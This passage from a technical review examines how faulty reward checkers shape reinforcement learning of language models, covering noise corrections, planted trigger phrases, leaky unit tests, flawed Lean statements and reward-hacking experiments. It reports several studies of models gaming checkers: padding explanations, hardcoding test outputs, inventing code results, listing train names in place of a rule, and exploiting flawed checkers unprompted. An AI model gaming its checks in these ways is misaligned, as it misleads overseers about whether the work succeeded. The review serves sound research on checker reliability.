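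If errors are random and their rates are known, the algorithm can correct for them. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, write ρ₀ for the false positive rate and ρ₁ for the false negative rate. Their backward correction replaces the reward r with

(r − ρ₀) / (1 − ρ₀ − ρ₁)

If a checker accepts 10% of wrong responses (ρ₀ = 0.1) and rejects 20% of correct ones (ρ₁ = 0.2), the backward correction gives accepted responses a reward of 1.29 and rejected ones −0.14. Correct responses then average 1 and wrong ones average 0, as with a perfect checker. The forward correction needs only ρ₁, and here it weights accepted responses by 0.2 and rejected ones by −0.8. Standard GRPO would cancel the backward correction when it subtracts the group mean and divides by the standard deviation, so the researchers feed the corrected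 values directly into the update.

They also tested errors that depended on the format of the answer. The checker accepted 20 percent of wrong answers in all formats, but it rejected 5 percent of correct answers in low-risk formats and 45 percent in high-risk ones. Training without correction lowered the average accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B across six benchmarks from 20.3 to 17.6 percent. With the two corrections, it rose to 31.2 and 31.9 percent. The fall is surprising because Rad and colleagues' equation predicts improvement when J is positive, and J was positive for both kinds of format (0.75 and 0.35). Unstable training may have contributed to the fall. If so, the corrections may have helped partly by making training steadier.

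Cai and colleagues calculated each flip in that test from a hash of the problem's source, its answer key and the response, so the same response to a problem always got the same verdict. But a hash has no pattern that a policy can learn, so for newly written responses these fixed errors act much like random ones.

Wrong answer keys cause errors that are harder to correct. In *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Zhu and Kang (2026) started with the labels that Shao and colleagues used for their incorrect reward. These were answers by Qwen2.5-Math-7B that were supposed to be wrong, but 8 of a random sample of 20 were correct. Zhu and Kang used OpenAI's GPT-5 Pro to list every valid answer to each problem, then used a symbolic checker and a GPT-5 judge to find labels that matched one. They removed those labels, 16.4 percent of the total, which left 12,769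 problems.

After training on the remaining labels, Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored 9.0 points lower on MATH-500 than after clean training, and about the same as after training with a format-only reward. The gap in Shao and colleagues' experiment was 5.0 points, so hidden correct labels may explain part of their surprising result. When Zhu and Kang used random integers as answer keys, accuracy fell 6.7 to 27.8 points below the untrained model. A random key seldom matches any response, and when it does, the rewarded answer is usually wrong.

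Five modified algorithms, including Cai and colleagues' forward correction, did no better than ordinary GRPO when half the answer keys were wrong. These corrections assume the same error rates on every question. When a question has a wrong key, the checker always rejects the correct answer, so reweighting its verdicts cannot recover a signal in favour of that answer.

| Planted error | Model and task | Rate | Loss against clean training (points) |
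|---|---|---|---|
| Rewards flipped for whole questions | Qwen2.5-7B, math | 40% | 3.8 |
| Rewards flipped for whole groups | Qwen3 8B, Python | 10% | 0.9 |
| Rewards flipped for single rollouts | Qwen3 8B, Python | 10% | 3.6 |
| Keys replaced by the model's own mistakes | Qwen2.5-Math-7B, math | 10% | 1.5 |
| Keys replaced by the model's own mistakes | Qwen2.5-Math-7B, math | 100% | 9.8 |

The losses measured in these papers are closer than their titles suggest, though one title calls imperfect checkers "good enough" and another calls noisy data "destructive". With half the keys wrong, Zhu and Kang's policies scored about 3 points lower on MATH-500 than policies from clean training, similar to the loss that Lv and colleagues measured with 40 percent flips. Part of the disagreement is about how large a loss is acceptable.

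When a checker's verdicts are flipped at random less than 50 percent of the time, correct answers still earn more reward on average, whereas a wrong answer key rewards the same wrong answer every time. Zhu and Kang therefore object that random flips are a poor model of deterministic checkers. The effect of random flips also depends on training settings. Gupta and Joshi report that flips caused losses of 0.2 to 30.7 points when El Mansouri and colleagues trained without clipping, and that restoring clipping in a short test recovered about 6 points.

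Zhu and Kang also ran the reverse experiment, removing errors that people had made instead of adding new ones. They took 600 problems from BIRD, a dataset for translating questions into database queries, and corrected 372 of the reference queries by hand. Across five models, training on the original queries gave 5 to 12 percent lower accuracy than training on the corrected ones.

### Errors that a policy can learn to trigger

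In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) planted errors in an otherwise exact checker. Unlike random flips, these were errors that the policy could learn to cause. The policy adds and subtracts three to six decimal numbers, as in 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756, and puts the result in a box. A generator supplies new problems at every step, so the policy cannot recall memorized answers or overfit to repeated problems. The main experiments trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base and OLMo3-7B for 500 steps with DAPO, a variant of GRPO, using 64 problems and 256 rollouts per step.

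The researchers compared random errors with systematic ones, which depend on something in the problem or the response, such as a particular word. After training, they measured accuracy on 500 new problems.

| Checker used in training | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 20.6% | 16.2% |
| Perfect | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Accepts a random 50% of wrong answers | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| Rejects a random 50% of correct answers | 84.1% | 80.0% |
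| Rejects correct answers that use a common formula marker | 85.2% | 93.0% |
| Accepts answers within 10% of the true value | 69.2% | 54.3% |
| Accepts any response containing "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% |
| Accepts any response containing "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% |

Egashira and colleagues sort the results of imperfect checking into delay, plateau and collapse. In a delayed run, the true reward lags behind clean training but eventually reaches a similar level. Random errors caused delay, as did rejecting the formula marker, which the policy learned to stop using. "Delayed" is a generous label for the OLMo3-7B run in which the checker rejected half of the correct answers, because that run ended 13.5 points below clean training and 500 steps were too few to tell whether it would have caught up.

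Even a checker that rejected every answer it detected as English only delayed learning. At first, it rejected nearly all correct answers. Qwen then learned to answer in Chinese, and OLMo learned to insert repetitive English words that caused the language detector to misclassify its answers. After that, both models improved at arithmetic.

In a plateau, the true reward rises but levels off below the level reached in clean training. The checker that accepted approximate answers was accepting almost every wrong answer by about step 50. Nearly all rollouts then earned a reward of 1, and because equal rewards produce zero advantages, learning stalled. With the "Certainly" trigger, the policy learned to open with that word and then do mostly sound arithmetic, but it got little training signal to improve because the opening already earned full reward.

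The Qwen policy trained on "Certainly" was less reliable than the one trained on clean rewards, but within 16 attempts it solved nearly as many problems, 90.0 percent compared with 91.0 percent. The gain in first-attempt accuracy may also have little to do with better arithmetic. Sampling from the untrained Qwen model at a lower temperature, which makes it choose likely words more often, gave 53.3 percent accuracy, not far below the 64.3 percent in the table.

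In a collapse, the true reward falls, often to near zero. The policy trained on "python" wrote code that it could not run and then invented the output, in one example answering −33.054 when the correct result was 79.637. Writing code and predicting its output had helped Qwen2.5-Math-7B on competition problems, but it failed badly on these sums. The "Certainly" and "python" checkers apply the same rule to different words, yet Qwen's final accuracy differed by 64 points between them.

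The pattern held in three repeated runs, with two other training algorithms, and in a shorter run of 250 steps on OLMo3-32B. In one run with a different algorithm, the policy rewarded for approximate answers stayed at its plateau until about step 200 and then began to decline slightly, so some plateaus may turn into declines with longer training.

### Frequency and conditional advantage

Egashira and colleagues defined the conditional advantage of a trigger to explain why one word caused a plateau and another a collapse. It is the average advantage that the rollouts containing the trigger would have under the perfect checker. Suppose a group has two correct and two wrong rollouts, with advantages of +1 and −1. A trigger that appears only in the wrong rollouts has a conditional advantage of −1, and one that appears in one correct and one wrong rollout has a conditional advantage of 0.

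They then trained OLMo3-7B with three-token phrases as triggers, one run per phrase. Each phrase appeared in 5 to 15 percent of the base model's responses. They used all 30 suitable phrases with a positive conditional advantage and a random quarter of the 119 with a negative conditional advantage.

| Trigger phrase | Initial frequency | Conditional advantage | Final true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
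| "to the result" | 12.1% | +0.27 | 0.68 |
| "add the first" | 5.1% | +0.21 | 0.72 |
| "let me verify" | 5.9% | −0.14 | 0.89 |
| "reason step by" | 12.8% | −0.13 | 0.02 |

Phrases with a positive conditional advantage tended to produce plateaus, because they spread along with correct reasoning. Phrases with a negative conditional advantage caused collapse if they were frequent and faded if they were rare. The policy rewarded for "reason step by" repeated the instructions in the prompt and never gave an answer. The policy rewarded for "let me verify" stopped using the phrase and learned arithmetic almost as well as it did with a perfect checker.

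Frequency may matter because it affects how often a group of rollouts contains the trigger phrase. If rollouts contain the phrase independently of each other, a group of four lacks it 78 percent of the time at a frequency of 5.9 percent, but only 58 percent of the time at 12.8 percent. In a group without the phrase, the corrupted checker returns the same rewards as the perfect one, so the update favours correct answers and makes a phrase associated with wrong answers rarer. In a group with the phrase, the update can favour it, and the phrase takes over if it spreads faster than correct answers displace it.

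A trigger that works only some of the time is less dangerous. When "python" earned the false reward with a probability of 80 percent, Qwen's accuracy at first fell towards collapse, then began to recover after about step 100. At 50 percent, the policy did not exploit the trigger, and training was close to normal. This is because a wrong answer with a trigger that works half the time earns 0.5 on average, so ordinary arithmetic earns more once the policy gets more than half the sums right. At 80 percent, it has to get more than 80 percent right, and if the trigger always works, ordinary arithmetic can never earn more.

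These results explain the outcomes well but are hard to use to predict them, because a developer needs to know the trigger and have a perfect checker to calculate a conditional advantage. The frequencies also cover a narrow range, and 18 runs hit a four-hour limit before reaching the planned 300 steps.

### One-sided errors and occasional perfect checks

A checker that accepts fewer wrong answers can lead to a worse outcome. Egashira and colleagues took the checker that accepts approximate answers and cut its accepted range in half, leaving only values above the truth or only values below it. The new checker accepted fewer wrong answers at the start of training, but final accuracy was lower, especially for OLMo.

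Suppose the true answer is 100. If the checker accepts anything from 90 to 110, a policy that makes small mistakes in both directions passes most often by aiming at 100. If the checker accepts only 100 to 110, the policy passes most often by aiming at about 105, so the narrower checker rewards consistent overestimation.

The researchers also tested whether occasional use of a perfect checker could prevent the damage. For errors that caused plateaus, using it on one step in ten was mostly enough to turn the plateau into a delay. For "python", using it that often only slightly slowed the collapse, and preventing the collapse required using it on every second step.

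In most cases the policy kept the trigger and learned to combine it with correct reasoning. The corrupted checker then accepted every rollout, so it produced no updates. All further learning came from the steps with the perfect checker, which let the policy become accurate while keeping the false trigger.

### An exact reward for reasons

A program can score the answer to a decimal sum exactly, but not the reasoning. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues, 2026) introduces a task in which a program can score the reasoning too. A set of rules allows or blocks a request according to ten features, such as the user's role and past violations. The model being trained sees the rules, the request and the decision, and explains the decision in a few sentences.

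There are only 124,416 possible requests, so the program can work out which features settle each decision. A set of features is sufficient if the decision stays the same whatever values the other features take. It is a minimal sufficient reason if removing any feature would make it insufficient. Precision P is the share of cited features that belong to some minimal reason. Recall R is the share of a minimal reason that the explanation cites, using the best match if there are several. The true reward is

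F₁ = 2PR / (P + R)

minus penalties for excessive length or a wrong statement of the decision.

The researchers made seven degraded versions of this perfect checker and trained Qwen3-4B against each for 150 steps. Before training, the policy had a true reward of 0.731 on 96 test cases from rule sets not used in training.

| Training checker | Selection error | Average score minus true reward | True reward after training |
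|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | 0 | 0 | 0.838, 0.905 |
| Sufficiency: ignores irrelevant features | 0.209 | +0.185 | 0.667, 0.639 |
| Recall only: ignores precision | 0.193 | +0.052 | 0.692 |
| Outcome only: ignores the reasons | 0.453 | +0.163 | 0.714 |
| Noise: misreads each feature 15% of the time | 0.192 | −0.060 | 0.678, 0.648 |
| Stale: lacks one of the rules | 0.066 | −0.083 | 0.875, 0.840 |
| Coarse: confuses related features | 0.036 | +0.020 | 0.844, 0.806 |
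| Judge: a language model extracts the cited features | 0.090 | −0.067 | 0.865 |

(Where the last column has two figures, they come from two runs with different random seeds.)

The sufficiency checker produced clear overoptimization. In the first run, the checker's score ended at 0.940 while the true reward fell from 0.731 to 0.667. The policy learned to pad its explanations with irrelevant features, because a sufficient set stays sufficient when features are added. One explanation from late in training cited eight features when only three mattered. Its precision was 0.375 and its recall was 1, so its true reward was 0.55, but the sufficiency checker gave it a perfect score.

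With the outcome-only checker, nearly every explanation stated the decision correctly, so all rollouts in a group usually earned the same reward, and 137 of the 150 steps produced no update. Noise also pushed the true reward below its starting level, but the noisy checker's scores were low as well, so the training curve would not have misled anyone. At this noise rate, the checker misread at least one feature in about 80 percent of explanations. The stale, coarse and judge checkers did little harm because they mostly ranked explanations in the right order, even when their scores were inaccurate.

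### Predicting the damage before training

Arunkumar and colleagues propose auditing a checker before using it. For 60 requests, they wrote test explanations of known quality. Some were faithful, some gave half the reason, and others listed every feature or only irrelevant ones. They measured selection error, which is the share of pairs with different true rewards in which the checker prefers the worse explanation, counting ties as half. They also recorded whether the checker scored explanations too high or too low on average. A short pilot run gave them an estimate of u, the share of training steps in which rewards within a group differ.

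High selection error combined with scores that are too high points to hacking, if the policy can produce the overrated behaviour. High selection error with scores that are too low points to weaker learning, and a pilot in which most groups have equal rewards points to stalled training. The researchers fitted the loss of true reward, compared with exact training, as

loss ≈ β · s · u

where s is the selection error. β was 1.81 for checkers that scored too high and 0.77 for those that scored too low. For the first sufficiency run, s = 0.209 and u = 0.547 give a loss of 0.207, close to the measured 0.204. For the outcome-only run, the formula gives 0.071, less than half of the actual 0.158.

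The close fit is weaker evidence than it looks because it uses 13 runs and relies on an audit that the researchers carried out after those runs had finished. Selection error also does not cleanly separate harmless checkers from harmful ones. The judge had a selection error of 0.090 and barely lowered performance, while a noisy checker with a lower selection error of 0.080 lowered it by 0.051.

The replication was a fairer test because the researchers committed to their predictions before training. They rewrote the training code in another framework and varied the model, its initial training and the numerical precision. Training with the sufficiency checker produced a lower true reward than exact training in all ten comparisons, by more than two standard errors in seven of them. It also encouraged padding in every comparison. The recall-only checker again did more damage than most of the other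 checkers.

The size of the loss did not replicate. It averaged 0.218 in the original runs but ranged from 0.017 to 0.096 in the new ones. In the first replication, the formula predicted a loss of 0.311, but the researchers measured 0.084. They tested several explanations, including the number of trained parameters and the precision of the weights, but none accounted for the difference. They conclude that the audit can indicate the direction and rough order of the damage but not its size.

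They also converted 14 real access policies into the same format, trained on nine and kept five for testing. This experiment could not measure damage because the task was too easy. Even the run with the exact checker produced no update on 85 of 150 steps.

### Which measure of exactness to use

A checker's overall error rate is a poor predictor of how training will turn out. In Egashira and colleagues' experiments, a checker that rejected nearly every correct answer at the start only delayed learning, while one that accepted about one in seven wrong answers caused training to collapse.

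Youden's J works better when errors are random, since its sign gives the direction of learning, but it does not fully determine how much harm the errors do. Arunkumar and colleagues cite an experiment by Mitsuhashi and colleagues on GSM8K in which random false negatives did more damage than false positives, the opposite of what Rad and colleagues measured. Rad and colleagues' equation is consistent with both results. At J = 0.3 and a starting accuracy of 80 percent, the initial learning signal J/σ is about 0.7 if all errors are false negatives and 1.3 if all are false positives. For a weak policy, false negatives give the larger signal.

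When a checker's errors are systematic, J measured before training can rank a worse checker above a better one. The checker that rejected English had a J close to 0, yet the policy learned under it. The policy collapsed under the checker that accepted "reason step by", which had a J of about 0.85.

Selection error may look like an improvement, but for a pass/fail checker it is J on another scale. Compare a correct response with a wrong one, and let the checker accept them with probabilities a and b. It prefers the wrong one with probability b(1 − a) and ties with probability ab + (1 − a)(1 − b). Counting ties as half gives

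selection error = (1 − a + b)/2 = (1 − J)/2

Selection error is still useful for graded scores, where J is not defined. The audit also let Arunkumar and colleagues detect a weakness before the policy learned to exploit it, because they included padded explanations among the test responses. An audit for the "python" error would need a test response containing that word.

The evidence is more consistent for the effect of reachability, which is how easily the policy can find and repeat a mistake the checker accepts. Egashira and colleagues tested a checker that accepted any response within a certain range of lengths. The policy found most ranges hard to hit, and the error usually only delayed training. A range near the policy's normal response length did more harm. In the replication by Arunkumar and colleagues, the smaller model Phi-3.5-mini lost 0.017 to the sufficiency checker at first, but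 0.087 after longer initial training had made it more capable. A better policy may therefore be more vulnerable to the same checker.

These experiments show what planted errors can do, but not how often real checkers contain errors that a policy can trigger. Most of the models had 1 to 9 billion parameters, and the tasks were narrow. Egashira and colleagues chose triggers that were easy to produce, whereas exploiting a flaw in a real test suite may require a specific and unusual program.

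Whether a model reaches an error during training depends on the model as well as the checker. The "python" checker made Qwen3-1.7B-Base collapse, but Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct never wrote the word during training and learned as if the checker were perfect. Because the checker was the same, no measure calculated from it alone could have predicted both results.

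## Training on real unit tests, answer checkers and logic checkers

The checkers in this section run where the policy cannot alter them, so it can change only what it submits. Answer matchers, unit tests and proof checkers still make mistakes, and they tend to make different ones. To measure how often ordinary checkers make mistakes, auditors grade responses a second time with a stricter standard.

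### Answer matchers

Answer matchers rarely accept wrong answers, but they can reject many correct ones. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (2025) tests three popular matchers on responses from a distilled DeepSeek model. Precision, the share of accepted answers that are correct, was above 99 percent for all three. Recall, the share of correct answers that the matcher accepts, was lower and fell to 78 percent on a set of hard problems. It also fell as models improved, because stronger models solve problems whose answers are harder for a program to compare. Gupta and Joshi report a recall of only 35 to 58 percent on general science questions.

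Cai and colleagues found the same imbalance on MATH-500, where a rule-based matcher wrongly rejected 52 of 500 responses and wrongly accepted none. On a problem about the probability that exactly four of seven islands have treasure, the matcher rejected the model's answer of 0.028672, although it equals the 448/15625 in the answer key.

Small differences in a matcher's configuration can greatly change which answers it accepts. *Where the Verifier Fails* (2026) compares matchers on 31,266 pairs of equivalent answers. Two configurations of the same library disagreed on 49.9 percent of the pairs, and since every pair was equivalent, one of the two was wrong in each disagreement. Gupta and Joshi report that the four configurations in this audit accepted between 53.8 and 95.2 percent of the pairs. The audit also found that one matcher consistently accepts an answer that is off by one when the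 key is 10,000 or more. A test set with few large answers would miss that flaw, so a measured precision of 99 percent does not guarantee the same precision on other problems.

A policy can avoid many false negatives by changing the format of its answers. Gupta and Joshi describe policies that learned to box their answers so that Math-Verify, a popular matcher, would accept them, much as the policy in the planted-error experiment switched to Chinese. This may be why more accurate checkers improve training less than we might expect. xVerify, a language model trained to compare answers, classified them far more accurately than Math-Verify, but using it as the reward improved the policy by only 0.8 points.

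Rejecting correct answers still does some harm after the policy adapts. *TinyV* (2025) uses a small language model to recheck answers the matcher rejects, and reports faster learning and better final performance. According to Gupta and Joshi, 38.5 percent of 226,000 rejected responses in that study were correct, and recovering such responses during training raised final accuracy from 51.8 to 54.5 percent. The study did not report how many wrong answers the small model accepted.

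### Unit tests

Unit tests run a program on a limited set of inputs, so a program can pass them and still fail on other inputs. MBPP, a set of short Python problems, has about three tests per problem. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Zhang (2026) sampled programs from untrained models and found that 15.3 percent of those that passed the original tests failed a much larger test suite.

Larger programs leave more room for such errors. SWE-bench Verified is a benchmark in which a model has to fix reported bugs in real software, and hidden tests decide whether each patch, or change to the code, succeeds. Rajan (2026), in *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, asked language models to write patches that pass the tests without solving the problem. Rajan then ran the patches that passed and compared their behaviour with that of the reference fix. Claude Sonnet 4 produced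 a passing patch that behaved differently on 22.4 percent of 49 tasks, and the stronger Claude Sonnet 5.5 did so on 57.8 percent. (Rajan's first version put the rate at 28.6 percent, and other papers still cite a figure of 28.5. Three of its 14 vulnerable tasks turned out to pass only with the correct fix.)

These rates overstate the risk in ordinary training, because the models were trying to cheat and could see part of the reference fix. When Rajan hid the fix, the stronger model's rate fell to 32.0 percent. A patch that behaves differently from the reference fix may also be valid. If we count only differences on inputs the bug report mentions, the rates with the fix visible are 8.2 and 21.8 percent.

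Rajan also examined patches from models trying to solve the task. SWE-smith is a public set of solutions that its developers selected for passing the tests and used to train a coding model. Among 873 of these patches, 19.4 percent differed from the reference on a case in the bug report, and a language model judged 6.9 percent to be wrong fixes. The figures for two other training sets were 5.4 and 2.3 percent. No person checked these verdicts. One wrong patch checked for the random seeds that the tests used and returned answers from a stored table.

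Tests for large programs also reject many correct fixes. In *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) audited SWE-Gym, a collection of training tasks from public software projects. Where a test looked too strict, they had language models write an alternative fix that followed the bug report, and ran the tests on it. Of the 2,001 tasks they judged, 55 percent had a test that rejected a reasonable fix. One bug report asked for a warning without giving its wording, but the hidden test required the original developers' exact sentence.

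They also found many false positives. Of 1,854 different patches that passed, 26 percent broke something that had worked before. This rate is higher than Rajan's partly because it includes damage to behaviour not covered in the bug report. The true rate may be somewhat lower, because when two authors reviewed 15 of the patches counted as breaking something, one judged 10 incorrect and the other 12.

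Tests can still accept wrong patches after careful repair. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) reports that its developers repaired or removed 480 of the 731 tasks in an earlier benchmark, many because their instructions omitted requirements. Rajan then attacked 100 tasks from the repaired version and got a wrong patch accepted on 23 of them. One of these patches was supposed to rewrite database queries but contained only a table of the 16 queries in the tests.

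### Proof checkers

A proof checker such as Lean verifies every step of a formal proof. If the checker works correctly, an accepted proof establishes the formal statement, but someone still has to translate the original problem into that statement. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (2026) lists ways the translation can go wrong, such as leaving out an assumption or using the wrong kind of number.

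Suppose the problem is to show that x² − 6x + 9 is never negative for any integer x. The proof should use the fact that the expression equals (x − 3)². If the Lean translation uses natural numbers instead of integers, the claim becomes trivial, because natural numbers in Lean have no negative values. A one-line proof would then earn the full reward without any algebra.

Other errors are harder to see. *Beyond LLM Judge* (2026) describes a formal statement about the zeros of Fresnel integrals, functions used in optics. A check that translated the statement back into ordinary language found it faithful. A later review of the proof found that the statement's assumptions contradicted each other. Any conclusion follows from a contradiction, so the proof was valid but showed nothing about the zeros. The project now replaces each theorem's conclusion with an arbitrary one and flags the proof if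 Lean still accepts it.

These faults are common enough to matter. Gupta and Joshi report that an audit of five formal benchmarks produced 4,833 findings, although the auditors had mechanical proof for only 398. They also describe a system that translates a model's answers into formal statements and tries to prove them. Its precision was 84.5 percent, so about one in six of the answers it accepted were wrong.

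If people supply the statements, a faulty one affects the reward for a single problem. But a policy that also writes the statements could learn to include contradictory assumptions, and this shortcut would work on every problem.

### Training with a leaky test suite

To see how false positives affect training, Zhang trained Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B-Instruct on 250 MBPP problems, with rewards from either the original tests or the larger suite, which has about 105 tests per problem. Zhang did five runs of 400 steps with each suite and kept everything else the same. Zhang fixed the main comparison before collecting the data and scored all ten runs on 292 new problems using the larger suites.

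The training reward was 8.37 points higher with the original tests, but accuracy on new problems was 0.20 points lower. The 90 percent interval for that difference runs from 0.74 points lower to 0.42 points higher.

The small difference is only limited evidence that leaks are harmless, because neither set of runs improved much. Accuracy rose by 2.3 to 2.9 points on new MBPP problems and by 1.6 to 1.7 points on HumanEval, a similar benchmark. A loss of 0.75 points, which the data only just rule out, would be about a third of the improvement. A leak could do more damage in a run where the policy has more to learn.

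False positives did not become more common either. They made up about 15 percent of rewarded programs throughout training, close to their share of the untrained models' passing programs. This matches the filter model, which predicts a constant proportion of wrong answers among accepted ones.

To check whether 400 steps were too few, Zhang trained two other small models for 800 steps, with three runs per model and suite. The share of false positives did not grow in either model. The result is convincing for DeepSeek-Coder-1.3B but much less so for Llama-3.2-1B, where the experiment had a 63 percent chance of missing a rise of about four percentage points.

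The larger suite measures true reward imperfectly. Zhang examined all 2,821 false positives from the first model's runs and confirmed that 48 percent were wrong programs (95 percent interval, 36 to 61 percent). The rest had other causes, such as extra tests that rejected correct code or used inputs that the problem did not allow.

An audit before training predicted on which problems false positives would be more common. Zhang sampled 16 programs per problem from the untrained model and marked the problems where some programs passed the original tests but failed the larger suite. During training, 45.9 percent of rewarded programs on the marked problems were false positives, compared with 2.1 percent on the others.

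The audit was less useful for predicting harm. On new problems with leaky tests, the first model did 1.6 points worse after training with the original suite, but DeepSeek-Coder did 1.4 points better. Zhang chose this comparison after seeing the data, so it is weak evidence either way.

### Training on repaired software tasks

Zhang and colleagues tested the effect of their SWE-Gym audit by training Qwen3.5-9B on different sets of 512 tasks. One set came from the original collection, and another, matched for difficulty, came from the audited collection. In the audit, they had either removed tasks that reject correct fixes or repaired them by stating the missing requirement. The table shows average accuracy over three runs.

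| Training tasks | SWE-bench Verified | SWE-bench Pro |
|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 57.2% | 53.8% |
| Original | 60.2% | 53.5% |
| Original, with never-solved tasks replaced | 61.3% | 51.4% |
| Audited | 62.6% | 56.2% |
| Audited, plus tests against false positives | 62.6% | 57.3% |

These figures come from the checkpoint in each run that scored highest on 100 separate development tasks, so they leave out any later decline. With the original tasks, development accuracy peaked at 52.5 percent at step 30 and fell to 48.0 percent by step 80. With the audited tasks, it ended at 53.0 percent. Both sets of runs repeated their tasks equally often, so repetition alone does not explain the difference.

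The decline on new tasks resembles overoptimization, but overfitting or instability could also have caused it. The experiment does not isolate the effect of wrong rejections either, because the audited set also contained more difficult tasks that the model could learn to solve.

The task with the unstated warning text shows how wrong rejections can mislead training. In one group of eight rollouts, every patch added a warning, but only the two that reproduced the original developers' sentence passed. Four of the other six failed only because their wording differed. GRPO therefore rewarded the policy for guessing or remembering the sentence. Unstated requirements differ from task to task, unlike an answer format, so the policy cannot learn one habit that satisfies them all.

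Many developers drop tasks that the model never solves, but this removes few of the errors that affect training. In the original set, 74 percent of never-solved tasks had a test that rejected correct fixes. Rollouts on these tasks almost all earned zero, so they produced almost no updates. The filter kept tasks that the model sometimes solved despite such a test, and these supplied about a fifth of the groups that produced updates.

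The extra tests against false positives had no clear effect on accuracy. They covered 143 tasks and caught about a quarter of the false positives. In two runs, the policy trained with the extra tests passed them only 0.4 and 1.8 percentage points more often than the policy trained without them. When training left them out, about 19 percent of the patches that passed the original tests on those tasks failed the extra ones, and that share stayed steady. This agrees with Zhang's result on MBPP, though the model here was larger and the programs were much longer.

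But the benchmarks also accept some wrong patches, so they could have missed an improvement. Zhang and colleagues cite another project, Arctic-SWE, that reported gains from strengthening tests on a much larger set of tasks, though with only one run per setting.

### A shortcut that spreads

In *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026) found that responses to puzzles about trains could pass the checker without doing the task. The model is given descriptions of several trains and their cars, told which trains go east, and asked to write a general rule, such as "a train goes east if it has a red car". The checker applies the rule to the same trains and compares the results with the given directions. A response that simply lists the eastbound trains by name also passes, although it contains no general rule.

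To catch this shortcut, the researchers made a second checker that renames the trains and cars but keeps their colours and other properties. A rule about red cars still works after the renaming, but a list of the old names fails.

Researchers trained two copies of Olmo-3-7B for about 500 steps, one rewarded by the original checker and the other by a stricter one. In the first copy, both checkers' scores rose together until about step 250. After that, the original checker's score kept rising while the stricter checker's score levelled off, and by the end they were about 3.5 points apart on a scale of 10. In the second copy, the gap stayed near zero.

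This contradicts the claim that proxy and true reward stay aligned when an exact program checks the answers. It does not show that true reward eventually falls, since the stricter score levelled off and the run ended at 500 steps. The stricter score may also be too generous. A response could identify each train by its own combination of colours and lengths, which would still pass after the names were changed but would not be a useful rule.

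Helff and colleagues ran this experiment to explain a pattern they had seen when testing existing models on 1,000 puzzles. On the hardest 250, GPT-5-nano used the shortcut 184 times and GPT-5 used it once. GPT-4o and several other models that the researchers believe had no RLVR training never used it. The researchers conclude that the shortcut is specific to models trained with RLVR.

The comparison does not fully support that conclusion. OpenAI has not published the training details of its models, and the models being compared differ in many other ways. Two OLMo-3 models also had RLVR training but never used the shortcut. OLMo-3.1-32B, which had more reinforcement learning than OLMo-3-32B, used it 13 times in the 1,000 puzzles, while OLMo-3-32B never did. This suggests that longer training can lead a model to use the shortcut, but 13 cases from one model are little evidence for a general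 trend. The controlled training experiment is much stronger evidence that the checker can cause the behaviour.

### An attempt to produce hacking

EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* describes an attempt to make models exploit flawed checkers during training. The group wrote roughly 750 coding problems and 26 kinds of flawed checker, with a secure checker for comparison. Some flaws were very easy to exploit, such as a checker that passes any program containing a particular comment. The problem descriptions included hints.

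Qwen 3 models with 8 and 14 billion parameters still learned to exploit the flaws very slowly, if at all, unless the prompt told them to look for exploits. In one run, the gap between the flawed and secure scores grew about five times more slowly than the reward. Many of the programs contributing to that gap were genuine attempts at the task with bugs that the tests missed, so measuring exploitation by the gap overestimates how often it was deliberate.

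EleutherAI then gave larger models supervised training on examples of 13 kinds of exploit and tested them on the other 13. When asked for exploits, Qwen 3 32B and GPT-OSS 20B, an open model from OpenAI, each found about 35 percent of them. Without that request, GPT-OSS still used exploits in about 25 percent of cases and Qwen in fewer than 5 percent. Models that are similarly able to find exploits can therefore differ greatly in how often they use them without being asked.

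### Why some leaks spread and others do not

Zhang explains the MBPP result by noting that the untrained models already wrote the same kinds of wrong program that later earned reward. Training appears to have selected these existing mistakes rather than taught new ones. On 9 of the 11 most persistent leaks, the typical wrong output was at least as common among the untrained models' false positives as it was after training.

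This explains where the false positives came from but not why they did not spread. They already made up about 15 percent of rewarded programs at the start. In the train puzzles, the two scores were initially close, so the shortcut must have been rare, yet it accounted for much of the later gain. So how common a mistake is before training cannot by itself explain why only the shortcut spread.

The results fit better with a difference in how widely each shortcut works. A policy can list trains by name in every puzzle, so each success reinforces a habit that will be rewarded again. A wrong MBPP program usually passes only the tests for its own problem. The largest leak let through 55 confirmed wrong programs, all different, so training had no single program to reinforce. Similarly, in Li and colleagues' multiplication experiment, a mistake spread most when the same wrong answer passed on every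 prompt.

The EleutherAI problems fall between these cases. If the 26 flaws were equally common, each exploit would work on about 4 percent of the problems. But the researchers also varied the mix of flaws and still saw only slow learning, so the share of problems a shortcut works on is probably not the only factor.

Models also seem to take more shortcuts on harder tasks. Helff and colleagues counted 40 shortcuts in the easier half of their puzzles and 458 in the harder half, although GPT-5-nano produced nearly three quarters of the total. Under GRPO, a shortcut is reinforced most when no honest response in the group passes, because it then receives all of the positive advantage.

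In 12 to 14 percent of the MBPP groups with at least one passing program, every passing program was a false positive. The share of false positives still did not grow, probably because reinforcing a wrong program on one problem did not help the policy pass the tests on another. A shortcut may first gain an advantage on hard problems, but it has to work on other problems too in order to spread.

Model size alone does not explain the difference, since false positives also held steady in the 9-billion-parameter model trained on SWE-Gym, which is larger than the model that learned to list trains. The models' inclinations might explain it, since Qwen and GPT-OSS behaved so differently. The breadth of the shortcut is the best-supported explanation, but none of these studies of real checkers varied how widely a shortcut works while keeping the model and tasks the same. A direct test would have to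 give many problems the same flaw and compare the result with giving the same number of problems unrelated flaws.

The number of false positives before training is a poor guide for choosing a checker. By that count, the MBPP tests would have looked much more dangerous than the train checker. Looking for one response pattern that passes on many problems would have revealed that the train checker was the greater risk.

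### Correct answers from invalid reasoning

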